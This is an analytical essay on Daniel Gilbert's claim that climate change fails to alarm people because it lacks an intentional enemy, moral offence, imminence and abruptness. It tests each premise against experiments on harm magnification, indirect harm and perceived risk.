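# Daniel Gilbert's argument that threats without an intentional enemy fail to alarm

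## Gilbert's argument and its premises

Daniel Gilbert is a Harvard psychologist who mainly studies how people imagine the future and how badly they predict what will make them happy. In July 2006 he wrote a short opinion article for the Los Angeles Times about why most people stay calm about climate change. He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats with four features, and that climate change lacks all four. Nobody intends it, it breaks no moral rule that people feel strongly about, it seems far off, and it arrives slowly. He was still making the argument in 2024.

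Gilbert's argument matters beyond climate change because many serious dangers have no intentional enemy, meaning no person or group that intends the harm. Air pollution is one, and so are two of the dangers that worry people about artificial intelligence (AI). Humans could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them, and many AI systems could make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or a method. If Gilbert is right about why people neglect climate change, they may well neglect these dangers too.

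Alarm is a strong response to a danger. People can feel it (fear, anger), state it (telling a pollster that they worry) or act on it (votes, laws, spending). They often do one without the others, and Gilbert switches between these meanings without saying so.

### How the essay arose

Gilbert posted the article on his blog the day it appeared, with an account of its origin. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, Gilbert (2006) writes that an editor at the Los Angeles Times telephoned him and asked why people weren't "freaking out" about global warming if it was as devastating as Al Gore said. The editor told him not to answer that people don't care about the future, because they quit smoking and save for retirement with the future in mind.

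Gilbert wrote that he wasn't sure he had ever consciously thought about the question, but the answers came quickly. He also described an odd feeling that he might one day see the essay as the only important thing he ever wrote.

The newspaper ran Gilbert's article on 2 July 2006 as "If only gay sex caused global warming", with a subtitle about why gay marriage and terrorism scare people more than a much deadlier threat. Three days later Emerson (2006), in *Gilbert*, forwarded a copy that had already circulated on a mailing list about existential risks, so its early readers included people who worry about human extinction.

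Gilbert's essay is an opinion article that cites no studies. His publication list, Harvard University's *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)*, includes it under essays and book reviews. Some of his scientific papers concern how people value future events, but judging by their titles, none tests the four features together. The essay is a good psychologist's opinion, which has some value, but evidence for its claims has to come from elsewhere.

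### The four features in the 2006 essay

Gilbert opens with the World Trade Center site, which he expects melting ice sheets to put under water. He considers this more likely in the next few decades than a terrorist sneaking onto an airplane and setting off a shoe bomb. Yet he complains that the American government would spend billions that year on preventing terrorism, which has the four features, and essentially nothing on preventing global warming, which lacks them.

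Gilbert first takes up intention. He jokes that global warming lacks a mustache, meaning that it has no villain. He argues that humans are social mammals whose survival has depended so heavily on working out what others want and plan that their brains fix on whatever people do on purpose. This is why, he says, people worry more about anthrax than influenza. If a brutal dictator or an evil empire had inflicted climate change on Americans, he writes, the war on warming would be the nation's top priority.

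Gilbert's next premise is that climate change does not cause moral offence. He argues that feeling disgusted or insulted moves people to act, whether by hitting someone or by voting. All societies have moral rules about food and sex, but none about atmospheric chemistry. He predicts that millions of people would protest in the streets if eating kittens caused climate change.

Imminence fits awkwardly with the editor's question, since the editor had already rejected the answer that people ignore the future. Gilbert avoids the conflict by treating attention to the future as a matter of degree. Brains have helped animals avoid present dangers for several hundred million years, which is why people duck a baseball within milliseconds. The ability to act on dangers that have not yet appeared is much newer. It leads people to floss and save for retirement, but he describes it as software "still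 in beta testing". He adds that if warming occasionally took out an eye, the federal workplace safety regulator would abolish it.

Gilbert's last premise concerns abruptness. People are very good at noticing changes in light, sound, temperature or size if the change is quick, but they put up with slow changes that they would reject if they happened overnight. Gilbert illustrates this with a refrigerator's hum and Los Angeles traffic. He also imagines a time machine, and says that if President Bush could spend a single day in 2056, he would come back ready to do anything to solve the problem. But the trip would make the harm present as well as sudden, so a reader can't tell which of the two would move him to act.

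### Later versions and the acronym

Gilbert's four reasons have hardly changed since, though their labels have. He presented the argument in October 2007 at Pop!Tech, a conference in Camden, Maine, and Zuckerman (2007), in *poptech happiness and risk*, blogged about the talk from the conference. Zuckerman's notes cover the same reasons and end with the claim that humans are good at sensing PAIN: situations that are personal, abrupt, immoral and now.

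Gilbert probably coined the acronym PAIN but did not keep using it. A commentary in the Canadian newspaper Niverville Citizen, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, credits him with it, and Zuckerman's notes also support this. Zuckerman prints the line without quotation marks, so he could have supplied the acronym himself while tidying up the talk, but that seems unlikely because the notes follow Gilbert's phrasing closely elsewhere. Gilbert doesn't use PAIN in the 2006 essay or in his later talk and interviews of 2014, 2019 and 2024.

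In a 2014 talk in Athens, *It's the end of the world as we know it*, Gilbert said that people respond to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. "Intentional" replaced "personal", "imminent" replaced "now" and "instantaneous" replaced "abrupt". He also added laboratory findings that the essay lacks, on unfair offers in economic games and on electric shocks, without naming the researchers.

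Ailsa Chang of National Public Radio took Gilbert through the same four words in a December 2019 interview, *Why Climate Change Threats Don't Trigger An Immediate Response From Human Brains*. She suggested that the teenage activist Greta Thunberg was presenting climate change as a wrong that older people had done to younger ones, and Gilbert agreed that this framing worked. Chang then raised farmers with ruined crops, for whom the danger is already here. Gilbert replied that these people were now up in arms, as his theory predicts, but that they were still a very small minority. He offered no figures for either claim.

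Gilbert gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Why our Brains Don't Fear Climate Change Enough* (Santos, 2024), a podcast interview with the Yale psychologist Laurie Santos. Her programme, The Happiness Lab, later reran it for Earth Month as *Why We're Better With Some Threats Than Others*. In the interview, Gilbert adds a standard of comparison that the argument had lacked, and he retracts more of it than he had anywhere else.

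### The argument as four premises

Put together from these versions, the argument has four premises:

1. People respond strongly to threats that have the four features.
2. Climate change has none of them.
3. That is why people and governments do so little about it.
4. The response ought to follow a threat's probability and magnitude instead.

Premise 4 is the only one about how people should respond, and in 2006 Gilbert leaves it unstated. He asks why people worry less about "the more likely disaster", which is a puzzle only for someone who thinks that worry should keep step with likelihood. By 2014 he was contrasting the brain with a computer that would work out its response from probability and consequences. In the podcast he credits the standard to Pascal and Fermat, the seventeenth-century French mathematicians who founded the theory of probability, and connects it with expected utility.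 The simplest version multiplies the two quantities:

expected harm = probability of the harm × size of the harm

If risks are judged by expected loss, a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives counts the same as the certain loss of 100. By this standard, it is a mistake both to overreact to small risks and to neglect large ones. Gilbert's Athens talk begins with an example of overreaction, the London Society for the Prevention of Premature Burial, founded in 1896. Its members lobbied for expensive laws against something that almost never happened.

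Expected harm is a standard for how much attention a threat deserves, but only a rough one for how much to spend on it. A billion dollars might greatly reduce one threat and barely reduce another with the same expected harm. Gilbert's comparison of budgets for terrorism and warming therefore shows less than he wants unless one also assumes that money spent on cutting emissions would have bought at least as much safety. This may well be true, but he doesn't argue for it.

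### From the features to the calm

Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2. Even if threats with the four features alarm people and climate change has none of those features, something else about climate change might alarm them, such as the size of the harm or warnings from scientists they trust. To explain why people stay calm, Gilbert needs the stronger claim that threats without the features fail to alarm people.

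Speaking in Athens, Gilbert says that threats lacking these four features do not make people react. A minute later he adds that people can respond to such threats, but only "through effort", as a deliberate action rather than a reaction. This version, in which the features govern only the automatic response, is probably the most defensible form of the argument. It is also much weaker than the claim implied by the essay's closing image of people asleep in a burning bed.

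Gilbert's thought experiments mostly suggest that a threat needs only one of the four features to cause alarm. He imagines versions of climate change involving a dictator, kittens, or a few lost eyes, and predicts full alarm each time, though he deliberately changes only one feature. But he also imagines lightning bringing down two airplanes on a New York skyscraper, and predicts that few people would remember the date. That catastrophe is as sudden and present as any, so in this case two of the four features are not enough. Remembering a date is a poor measure of alarm, though, so the conflict may be milder than it looks. Kristof (2009), in *When Our Brains Short-Circuit*, a newspaper column that quotes Gilbert at length, makes the more modest claim that the threats that get attention "tend to have" the features.

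The choice decides what would count as evidence against him:

- If each feature is sufficient, one danger that has a feature and leaves people calm is a counterexample. Premise 2 also becomes fragile, because climate change must then lack all four features completely.
- If each feature is necessary, the counterexample is a danger without an enemy, or without moral offence, that alarmed people anyway.
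- If the features only contribute, no single case can refute the claim. One has to compare threats that differ in one feature and see how much the response changes, and a small change would leave most of the calm about climate unexplained.

The third reading is the easiest to believe and the hardest to build premise 3 on.

On any reading, the four features overlap. In the podcast Gilbert calls moral harm "very intertwined" with intention, because moral harms come from agents. He also uses intention in several senses. Sometimes he means a face (according to Zuckerman's notes on the 2007 talk, global warming lacks one), sometimes an agent of any kind, and sometimes a wish to do harm, as when he tells Santos that a shove in the street means nothing if the other person tripped. By-product harm, which people cause while pursuing some other aim, involves agents but no wish to do harm. Gilbert puts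 climate change in this class, saying that people warm the planet only incidentally. Yet in the same interview he grants that a tanker spill makes everyone rise up and demand that Exxon clean it up, although nobody means to spill the oil. By his own account, then, people can be outraged without an intentional enemy, at least when the harm is sudden and there is a company to blame.

### Having a feature and seeming to have it

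Gilbert mostly writes as though climate change lacks the features that trigger alarm. But he explains alarm by what brains detect, which makes it depend on how a threat appears to the person facing it. He speaks this way in the 2019 interview, where he says climate change "doesn't seem like it's a person" and doesn't come across as an affront to decency.

This turns premise 2 into a claim about particular audiences at particular times, which can become false. Almost from the start, Gilbert has treated the premise as something to change. According to We Blog the World's *Why Global Warming Isn't a Major Concern for Americans*, he was asked after the 2007 talk how to design a better reaction, and he said people should give the threat a human face and morals and present it as urgent now. He told Chang much the same twelve years later.

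By 2024 Gilbert had doubts. He told Santos that naming the head of Exxon did not seem to have made anyone angrier at the company than they already were, though he allowed that there might be data to the contrary. He also thought that the damage from global warming had arrived and that people were paying more attention because of it. On his own account, then, the threat is now imminent for many people, but it has been hard to give them a villain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Thinkers gather to act on world problems*, a report on the 2007 conference, quotes him as saying that global warming pushes none of our panic buttons, a claim he could hardly make today without exceptions.

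### Which alarm?

The editor asked about felt alarm. Gilbert responded in his essay with a question about worry, but supported it with a comparison of government budgets, which reflect alarm acted on. Others have followed him in mixing the feeling with the action. Columbia University's State of the Planet's *Evolutionary Psychology of Climate Change* (2012) opens with the question of why "we" haven't rallied our collective power against climate change, then soon turns to explaining why fewer than half of adults worldwide see warming as a threat to themselves and their families. Kristof compares the fury in Congress over moving Guantánamo inmates to American prisons with the narrow House majority for a climate bill.

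Gilbert's evolutionary story is about quick reactions in a single brain, so it fits felt alarm best. In Athens he says that problems like global warming do make people worried and concerned, but don't produce nausea, disgust or a sense of insult. He thus concedes that they produce stated alarm. The argument would also have to explain how a lack of disgust leads to a lack of laws through voters, parties and industries. On this, Gilbert says in the essay only that moral emotions are the brain's call to action.

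In the podcast, he comes close to abandoning that step. He says people don't act partly because nothing one person does seems to make any difference, a reason unrelated to the four features. He points out that Americans save for retirement because employers withhold the money, not because anyone's foresight has improved. He adds that many people have a deep economic interest in the continued use of fossil fuels, and that voters have to elect a government that will tell them no. He ends by saying, with an apology as a psychologist, that fixing the problem takes much less psychology than politics. That remark is compatible with the 2006 essay's explanation of why a melting ice sheet doesn't make the heart race, but the essay would need much more support to explain why governments spend so little.

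## Whether intended harm weighs more than the same harm unintended

Gilbert's joke that global warming lacks a mustache depends on the testable claim that people respond more strongly to a harm when someone meant to cause it. Gilbert uses intention in several senses, so a test needs a stricter definition. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a paper about political hostility, people see an act as intentional when they think the actor both knew its consequences and wanted them. A factory owner who knows that his smoke makes the neighbours ill, but wishes it didn't, has the knowledge but not the desire.

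On this definition, harm can have three kinds of cause:

- In harm by nature, no person causes the damage. A drought ruins a crop.
- In by-product harm, people cause the damage while pursuing some other aim. They may foresee it, like the factory owner, or fail to foresee it, like a driver who skids on ice.
- In intended harm, people want the damage, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. A farmer burns down a rival's barn.

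Climate change does harm as a by-product, and the replications in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* confirmed that people tend to judge such harm as less wrong than harm done directly. But Gilbert mostly compares natural threats with enemies, setting influenza against anthrax and lightning against the attacks of 11 September 2001. Even if people respond far more strongly to an enemy, they may not treat climate change like lightning, because a human cause might be enough to strengthen their response whether or not anybody wanted the harm.

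### The pay cut and the river

The best-known evidence comes from Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not*. The two Princeton psychologists described the same damage to every participant and changed only the account of how it happened. Participants judged the damage to be larger when they believed someone had intended it, an effect Ames and Fiske call harm magnification.

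In one experiment, 80 people read about a profit-sharing company whose chief executive made a bad investment, which cut the employees' pay. Some participants read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had secretly expected the loss to make people work harder. According to the Association for Psychological Science's column *Budgets and Biases*, the consequences were the same in both versions: worry about debts, postponed family holidays and lower credit ratings. The employees knew nothing about the investment or the motive, so a sense of betrayal could not have added to their suffering. Participants who thought he had done it on purpose still rated the harm 39 percent higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

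A rating from 0 to 100 has no right answer, so Ames and Fiske also had people estimate a sum of money. Fifty-five participants read about farmers whose river had dried up, destroying their crops. They then saw seven costs in rapid succession, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, and estimated the total, which was actually $2,862. Participants who read about an unintended shortage estimated $2,753 on average, about 4 percent too low. Those who read that a man had deliberately diverted the water estimated $5,120 on average, about 79 percent too high.

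A drought almost certainly caused the harm in the unintended version of this study, though accounts differ. Scientific American describes a man who diverted the river by accident. *Intent to Harm*, a press release from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, attributes the harm to a drought, and the column attributes it to a lack of rain. So does Thinking Slowly's *Making the Bad Seem Worse* (2013), a blog post on the research, whose author points out that Ames and Fiske could not analyse the wish to blame in this scenario because nobody was responsible for the weather. That remark makes sense only if the unintended version had no culprit.

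Unlike the drought, the hostile neighbour is a person who caused the shortage and wanted the harm, so participants may have inflated the damage simply because a person caused it. The pay-cut study avoids this problem because the same man causes the loss in both versions, but it has no true figure to check the ratings against.

Ames and Fiske also considered whether participants knew roughly the right sum but inflated it to punish the landowner. Participants still overestimated the damage when they were offered money for accuracy and given a separate space for punitive damages.

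### The wish to blame

Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate intended harm because they want to build a case against the culprit. In some of the studies they measured how much participants wanted to blame, condemn and punish him, then checked whether intention still predicted the estimates of harm after controlling for this wish. If the link disappears, the wish to blame can account for all of it. The abstract of *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not* describes the effect as "fully mediated by blame motivation".

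This kind of analysis can't establish whether the wish to blame or the view of the harm came first, because the same people reported both. People who already thought the damage was terrible might have wanted to blame someone for that reason. The analysis also leaves out the river study, which had the clearest numbers.

Ames and Fiske (2015), in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, went on to measure the wish to blame more directly, using methods from animal research. Researchers can gauge how much a rat wants food by whether it picks food over something else it likes, and by how hard it will work to get it. Ames and Fiske gave participants a choice between blaming and other appealing tasks. Those who had read about an intentional harm chose to blame, condemn and punish more readily than those who had read about an unintentional one. A second experiment used the effort,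 rate and duration of blaming as further signs of motivation, and a preliminary one ruled out an alternative explanation for the earlier results.

There is fairly good evidence that intention makes people want to blame, but less that wanting to blame inflates their estimates of the harm. To show that, researchers would have to change how much people want to blame while keeping the intention the same.

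The size of the river effect is also uncertain. If Ames and Fiske split their 55 participants evenly, each version had fewer than thirty readers. The participants saw the costs only briefly, so they had to guess the total, and a wish to blame can influence a guess more than a calculation. The column compares them with lawmakers and budget officials adding up numbers, but officials have staff, spreadsheets and time, and harm magnification might be much smaller under those conditions.

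### Similar results with other materials

Other researchers have mostly tested the idea with new stories instead of repeating the river study. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated how harmful a person's action was, from 1 to 9. The accidents and deliberate acts covered the same range of harms, yet all three groups rated the deliberate acts as more harmful. The gap was wider among judges and attorneys, who rated intentional harms about the same as the comparison group did but rated accidental harms as less severe.

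The wording of the question weakens this result, though, because people asked how harmful an action was may judge the action as well as the damage. Lawyers in particular routinely treat intended and accidental injuries differently in their work.

A similar problem affects *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation*, which concerns people who use elements of another group's culture. Ratings of the harm averaged 4.49 when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in the control group and 2.32 when the person meant well. The study shows that good intentions can make a harm look smaller, but the intention may be part of the harm here, since an insult hurts largely because somebody means it. The ratings also can't be checked against a sum of money.

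The same may be true of physical pain. Gray and Wegner (2008), in *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, gave people electric shocks and found that the shocks hurt more when people believed a partner had chosen to deliver them. This is probably the sort of finding Gilbert had in mind when he mentioned electric shocks in Athens. *Responsibility, Intent, and Donor Behavior* (2012), a commentary on who helps the victims of natural disasters, states more broadly that people perceive intentional harms as more painful and more deserving of compensation. If deliberate injuries do feel worse, people are partly right to count them as worse.

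This can't fully explain harm magnification, because the employees in the pay-cut study didn't know that their boss meant to hurt them. People also seem to adjust their picture of the victim. Scientific American describes a study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose nurse cut off her food supply. Participants who thought the nurse had done it intentionally credited Ann with more mental faculties than those who thought it was unintentional, though her condition was the same either way.

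Intention seems to make the same harm look larger, at least when people learn about it from a short story and have to put a number on it immediately. The evidence for the size of this effect outside the laboratory is weaker.

### Human causes without an enemy

None of this bears much on by-product harm, and the little evidence that does fits poorly with Gilbert's argument. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014), in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*, found that people judged the same bad outcome, such as the number of birds killed by an oil spill, more negatively when humans had caused it than when nature had. Nobody spills oil to kill birds, so human responsibility can make a harm seem worse even without an enemy. The same effect should make climate change seem worse, at least to people who accept that humans cause it.

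Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting (2024), in *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events*, studied behaviour. They started from attribution science, which estimates how much humans contributed to past harmful climate events. In an online experiment with 3,031 people, they tested whether attributing a past event to human causes changes what people do next, even when the information should make no difference to someone who cares only about consequences. They found that attribution helped prevent further harm. The experiment was an abstract version of the climate problem, but it comes closer than the river study to what Gilbert wants to explain, because it concerns what people do about a danger that nobody wants.

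A human cause can also make people less willing to take some kinds of action. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* reports research by Hanna Zagefka of Royal Holloway, University of London, and others, finding that people are less likely to donate after a disaster if people caused it. The article gives the example of dams that fail in a storm because corrupt officials had them built badly. Readers may well be angrier about such a disaster than about a storm alone, yet they give less to the victims. Whether a human cause raises alarm therefore depends on whether one measures anger, prevention or help. Gilbert's argument is mainly about prevention, and the evidence from Diekert and colleagues suggests that a human cause encourages it.

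### How much intention counts when the harm is severe

Gilbert applies his argument to one of the largest dangers there is, so it matters whether intention counts for as much when the harm is great. *Which Matters More* (Li, Xiao and Sun, 2025) studied this using short stories about everyday harms, given to Chinese participants who were mostly in their early twenties. In one story, a woman called Sun Yao sprays insecticide. Depending on the version, she believes either that her neighbour is out or that he is at home and will be harmed, and he is either unaffected or badly poisoned. Participants rated how intentional her action was, how bad the outcome was and how much blame she deserved.

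Li and colleagues then calculated how well the ratings of intention and outcome predicted blame, using a standardised weight that is higher when blame follows a rating more closely. Among 623 people judging six such stories as outside observers, the weight was 0.70 for intention and 0.26 for outcome.

In a later experiment, 930 people read stories in which the harm was either minor or severe. In one story, a man's colleagues ate bad sushi and got either diarrhoea or a life-threatening infection. Some participants judged as observers, and others imagined being the victim.

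| Who judges | Harm | Weight of intention | Weight of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Minor | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Observer | Severe | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Imagined victim | Minor | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Imagined victim | Severe | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Observers gave intention over a third less weight when the harm was severe than when it was minor. Imagined victims gave the outcome more weight than the intention in both cases, and the small drop in the weight they gave intention was not statistically significant.

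Intention mattered less to observers as the harm grew. If this pattern continued up to catastrophes, it would count against Gilbert, whose argument requires the absence of an enemy to matter a great deal when the danger is enormous. The results for participants who imagined being victims are arguably more relevant, because people threatened by a danger are its potential victims. These participants cared more about what happened than about why.

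One weakness of the inference is that Li and colleagues measured blame rather than alarm, and a person can blame nobody for a tsunami and still be terrified of it. Their severe cases also involved only a few very sick people, so the trend they found with sushi may not hold for the melting of an ice sheet. Blame was also higher overall when the harm was severe. If many participants were already close to the top of the scale, intention had little room to raise their ratings, which could make it look less important than it is.

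The stories also blur the line between intended and by-product harm. Li and colleagues describe Sun Yao in the "negative intention" version as knowing that her spraying will harm the neighbour, but not as wanting to harm him. She may simply want to get rid of insects, which by the stricter definition would make the harm a foreseen by-product. Participants blamed people like her much more than people who expected no harm, which suggests that knowledge explains much of the reaction that Gilbert attributes to malice. Many people who profit from fossil fuels now know that the fuels cause harm. Unlike Sun Yao, each of them adds only a little to the damage, and the victims can rarely trace it to anyone in particular.

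### From past damage to future danger

Most of these experiments concern past harm, while Premise 1 is about threats. People who add up a farmer's losses have no reason to feel afraid, and a person might exaggerate what an embezzler stole without fearing embezzlers. People who remember past attacks as worse than they were would plausibly also expect worse from future attacks, but Ames and Fiske did not test this.

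The closest evidence on future harm is *What's Wrong is Wrisky* (Relihan-Johnson, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of California, Irvine, on whether people think an action is more dangerous when they think it is immoral. Relihan-Johnson first asked 277 students about ten political issues. For every issue, students who judged it more immoral also tended to think physical harm was more likely to follow. The correlations ranged from 0.25 for American military operations overseas to 0.66 for legal recreational marijuana, with oil and coal at 0.31. The students might have condemned things because they thought them dangerous, so the correlations alone don't show that morality affects judgments of risk.

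In his next study, Relihan-Johnson varied the intention behind an action and asked 410 people how likely a bad outcome was. In one story, Kevin leaves for Las Vegas airport an hour and a half before his flight. In the unintentional version, another driver runs a red light and hits his car. In the intentional version, he stops at a casino, loses track of time and gambles away half of his children's college fund. People who read about intentional actions judged them more immoral and riskier. In a third study, bad intentions generally raised perceived risk, while good and ambiguous intentions tended not to differ in their effect.

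This gives some support to premise 1, because it links intention to a judgment about the future. But Kevin chooses only to gamble. Missing his plane would be a by-product of that choice, as warming is a by-product of burning coal. The study therefore supports the idea that people see more danger in the side effects of conduct they disapprove of, but it provides little evidence about how they see enemies who want the harm itself. Kevin's gambling is also evidence of his character, since someone who loses track of time while gambling with his children's college fund probably is more likely than most people to miss a flight.

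Gilbert thinks that people overreact to terrorism and underreact to warming. Even if harm magnification applies fully to future dangers, it explains only the overreaction. In the river study, the estimates of the drought's damage were nearly right, while those of the intended harm were too high. Thinking Slowly also describes this contrast as intriguing. It looks like overreaction to enemies without underreaction to natural harm.

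Money spent on preventing one harm can't be spent on another. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Ames and Fiske think policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks when some of that money would be better spent on global warming or malnutrition. This may well happen, but it differs from the mechanism in Gilbert's essay, where people fail to notice the danger at all. In Ames and Fiske's account, people could see warming quite accurately and still spend too little on it because too much goes to preventing intended harms.

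Harm magnification could also explain only part of the spending gap Gilbert complains of, in which the government spends billions on terrorism and essentially nothing on warming. Participants in the river study estimated the intended damage at 1.9 times the natural damage, and those in the pay-cut study rated the intended harm about 1.4 times as high as the unintended harm. If the expected harm from warming were ten times that from terrorism, and people counted the harm from terrorism at nearly double its true size, warming would still look more than five times as bad.

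### Anthrax and influenza

Gilbert's own example of fear of future harm is anthrax. In the 2006 essay he puts its annual death toll at roughly zero and influenza's at between a quarter and half a million people. He cites no survey showing that people worry more about anthrax, but it is easy to believe of Americans in the years after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and news organisations in 2001.

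But the two diseases differ in more than intention. Inhaled anthrax kills a large share of the people who catch it, even with treatment, while most people who catch influenza recover within a week or two. Influenza comes back every winter and most adults have had it, whereas few Americans had thought about anthrax before 2001. Influenza mostly kills people who are old or already ill. The anthrax letters killed five people, and their targets included senators and journalists, who are unusually able to get a danger covered in the news. The letters also arrived within weeks of the attacks on New York and Washington, when people were already afraid. Any of these differences could make people worry more about anthrax, and so could dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal.

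Gilbert's use of death tolls is also unfair to the worriers. His own standard is expected harm, and deaths in a typical year are a poor guide to expected harm when a danger is rare but potentially huge. If an attack had a one-in-a-hundred chance of happening each year and would kill 100,000 people, the expected harm would be 1,000 deaths a year, but about nine decades out of ten would pass without an attack. Someone who looked only at the past toll would call the threat imaginary. These numbers are invented, and the expected toll of influenza may still be far higher, but showing that requires an estimate of future attacks.

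A fairer comparison would keep the disease the same and change its source. People occasionally catch anthrax from infected animals or their hides. Researchers could describe an anthrax outbreak that killed five people to two groups, tell one that it came from a batch of hides and the other that it came from a contaminated letter, and ask how worried they were about their own safety. The letter would probably worry people more. But some of that extra worry would be sensible, because someone who has sent one such letter may send another.

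### Whether the extra weight is a mistake

This last point is a problem for premise 4, which says that the response to a threat should follow its probability and magnitude. Gilbert treats a strong reaction to intention as a departure from that standard, but intention is often evidence about probability.

In the river study, the farmers lose $2,862 whether the cause is a drought or a hostile landowner. If a drought like this comes one year in ten, the expected loss next year is about $286. If the landowner has an even chance of diverting the river again, the expected loss is about $1,431, five times as much. A farmer who worries more about the landowner is following Gilbert's formula correctly, because the same past loss is stronger evidence of future losses when someone intended it.

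Enemies, unlike droughts, also adapt. A terrorist who finds the airports guarded may attack trains instead. This makes past experience a worse guide and gives people a reason to worry about attacks that have never happened. Enemies can also be deterred. A landowner who expects a lawsuit may leave the river alone, and a visible response to one crime may prevent others, so punishing a crime can prevent more harm than the crime caused. Ames and Fiske themselves link the wish to blame with "social prediction and control" in the 2015 paper, which fits this defence well.

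The defence doesn't excuse the mistake in the river study. Participants had to add up seven costs, and neither the landowner's future plans nor the value of deterring him could change the sum. It can be reasonable to worry more about an intended threat, but not to exaggerate the damage it has already done. The same people may well do both, which makes it hard to tell how much of the public's fear of terrorism is justified.

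Attackers' ability to adapt can also be a reason to spend less. If guarding airports just sends attackers to train stations, each dollar spent on airports buys less safety than it seems to. Terrorists also want to frighten people and provoke expensive reactions, so a society that always gives their attacks extra weight gives them some of what they want.

These reasons don't apply only to enemies. Influenza viruses have no intentions, yet they adapt so quickly that people need a new vaccine nearly every year. By-product harm also repeats, often more reliably than malicious harm, because the conduct that causes it is profitable or convenient. A power station burns coal every day, while an arsonist might stop at one barn. People who do harm as a by-product can also often be deterred more easily than people who want the harm. A coal company mostly wants money, so a tax or fine can change what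 it does, but the same fine would mean little to someone prepared to die in an attack. The standard that Gilbert borrows from Pascal and Fermat therefore gives a good reason to treat human causes differently from the weather, but that reason gives climate change extra weight too.

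## Whether a threat must offend morality to alarm

People can do wrong without wishing anyone harm, so a threat with no enemy may still cause moral offence. Gilbert treats such offence as a separate requirement for alarm. He reasoned in 2006 that anger and disgust push people to act, and that climate change arouses neither.

The idea that moral feeling moves people to act has reasonable support. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, cite research in which moral convictions strongly predicted whether Americans voted in presidential elections, among both liberals and conservatives. That research can't show that moral conviction caused people to vote, though, since people who care about an issue for other reasons may both see it as a moral matter and vote.

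Gilbert's claim that climate change doesn't provoke moral feeling rests on his remark that no society has a moral rule about atmospheric chemistry. This is true, but no society has a moral rule about the chemistry of arsenic either, and people still condemn poisoning. People usually judge new acts by existing rules. If burning coal floods a stranger's house, the rule against harming strangers already covers it. Gilbert has to explain why people don't feel that the rule applies.

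Gilbert's examples come from a narrow part of morality. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, which covers contamination and the sacred and is linked to disgust. Gilbert's examples of gay sex and eating kittens mainly concern purity, and flag burning mainly concerns loyalty. He says little about harm and unfairness, the most obvious moral problems with climate change.

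By 2024 Gilbert was explaining moral offence by honour rather than disgust. He told Santos that moral harms are more like insults than injuries. You might not mind much if he took your pencil or bumped your car, he said, but you would attack him if he called your mother a dirty name, because insults threaten your standing among other people. On this version, a threat that nobody intends could never offend, because somebody has to deliver an insult. Moral offence would then add nothing to intention as an explanation. Disgust doesn't need a culprit, since sewage on a beach revolts people whether a company dumped it or a storm washed it up. The 2006 version, which relied on disgust, is therefore more useful to test.

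### Offence without intention, and intention without offence

Intention and offence usually come together, because most people who set out to hurt others are doing wrong. But they can come apart.

Negligence offends people even when nobody intends harm. If a surgeon operated while drunk and killed a patient, the hospital's other patients would be outraged as well as frightened. Negligence is also a fairer comparison for climate change than Gilbert's lightning strike, because people who sell and burn fossil fuels have had plenty of warning.

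In war, a threat can be intentional without being morally offensive. A pilot who lawfully bombs an ammunition depot means to kill the soldiers guarding it, and his own side thinks he is right to. The guards may even accept that soldiers on both sides do this to each other, but they will still run for shelter. Gilbert could fairly answer that a falling bomb has the other three features he says cause alarm, but the case shows that people can be terrified by something that doesn't offend them morally.

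People can also take offence at something that poses no danger. Gay sex, which Gilbert put in his title, harms nobody, yet several American states voted on banning gay marriage in the year he wrote. Some opponents did predict damage to families and society, which fits Relihan-Johnson's finding that people see more risk in conduct they consider immoral. But many of them probably disapproved before they predicted any damage.

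A threat can frighten people without offending them, but moral offence may matter more for whether they act on their alarm. Santos suggested something like this in the podcast, saying that climate change can scare people but doesn't outrage them, and Gilbert agreed that outrage has a special power to drive behaviour. If so, the lack of moral offence would help explain why people who tell pollsters they are worried about warming don't march or vote over it.

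### The liver list and the zoo

Climate change might offend less than other harms because it is a by-product of things people do for ordinary reasons. Evidence that people judge such indirect harm more leniently than direct harm goes back to a 2002 study by psychologists Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports a 2018 replication of two of their scenarios, with plans publicly registered beforehand.

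In one scenario, X runs the database that allocates livers for transplant. First in line is Mr Y, a former alcoholic who ruined his liver by drinking. Under the rules, past drinking doesn't count, but X decides to break them. He can lower Mr Y's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20 points. In the other scenario, a parasite threatens a zoo that keeps 200 species that are extinct elsewhere. The zookeeper can painlessly poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, which wipes out five species, or he can poison the parasite itself, knowing that the poison will also wipe out five species. Participants said which option was more wrong, or that both were equally wrong.

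On average, people thought the direct option was worse. The table gives the size of this effect as Cohen's *d*, which is the distance between the average answer and "equally wrong", divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Sample | People | Liver list | Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royzman and Baron, 2002 (eight scenarios together) | 54 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
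| Hong Kong students, 2018 | 46 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| American online workers, 2018 | 314 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| All three combined | 414 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The combined figures slightly overstate the effect because they include the original study. In the larger replication, the effect was a third to a half of its original size. The choice of scenarios may explain some of this gap, since the researchers had the wording of only two of the original eight.

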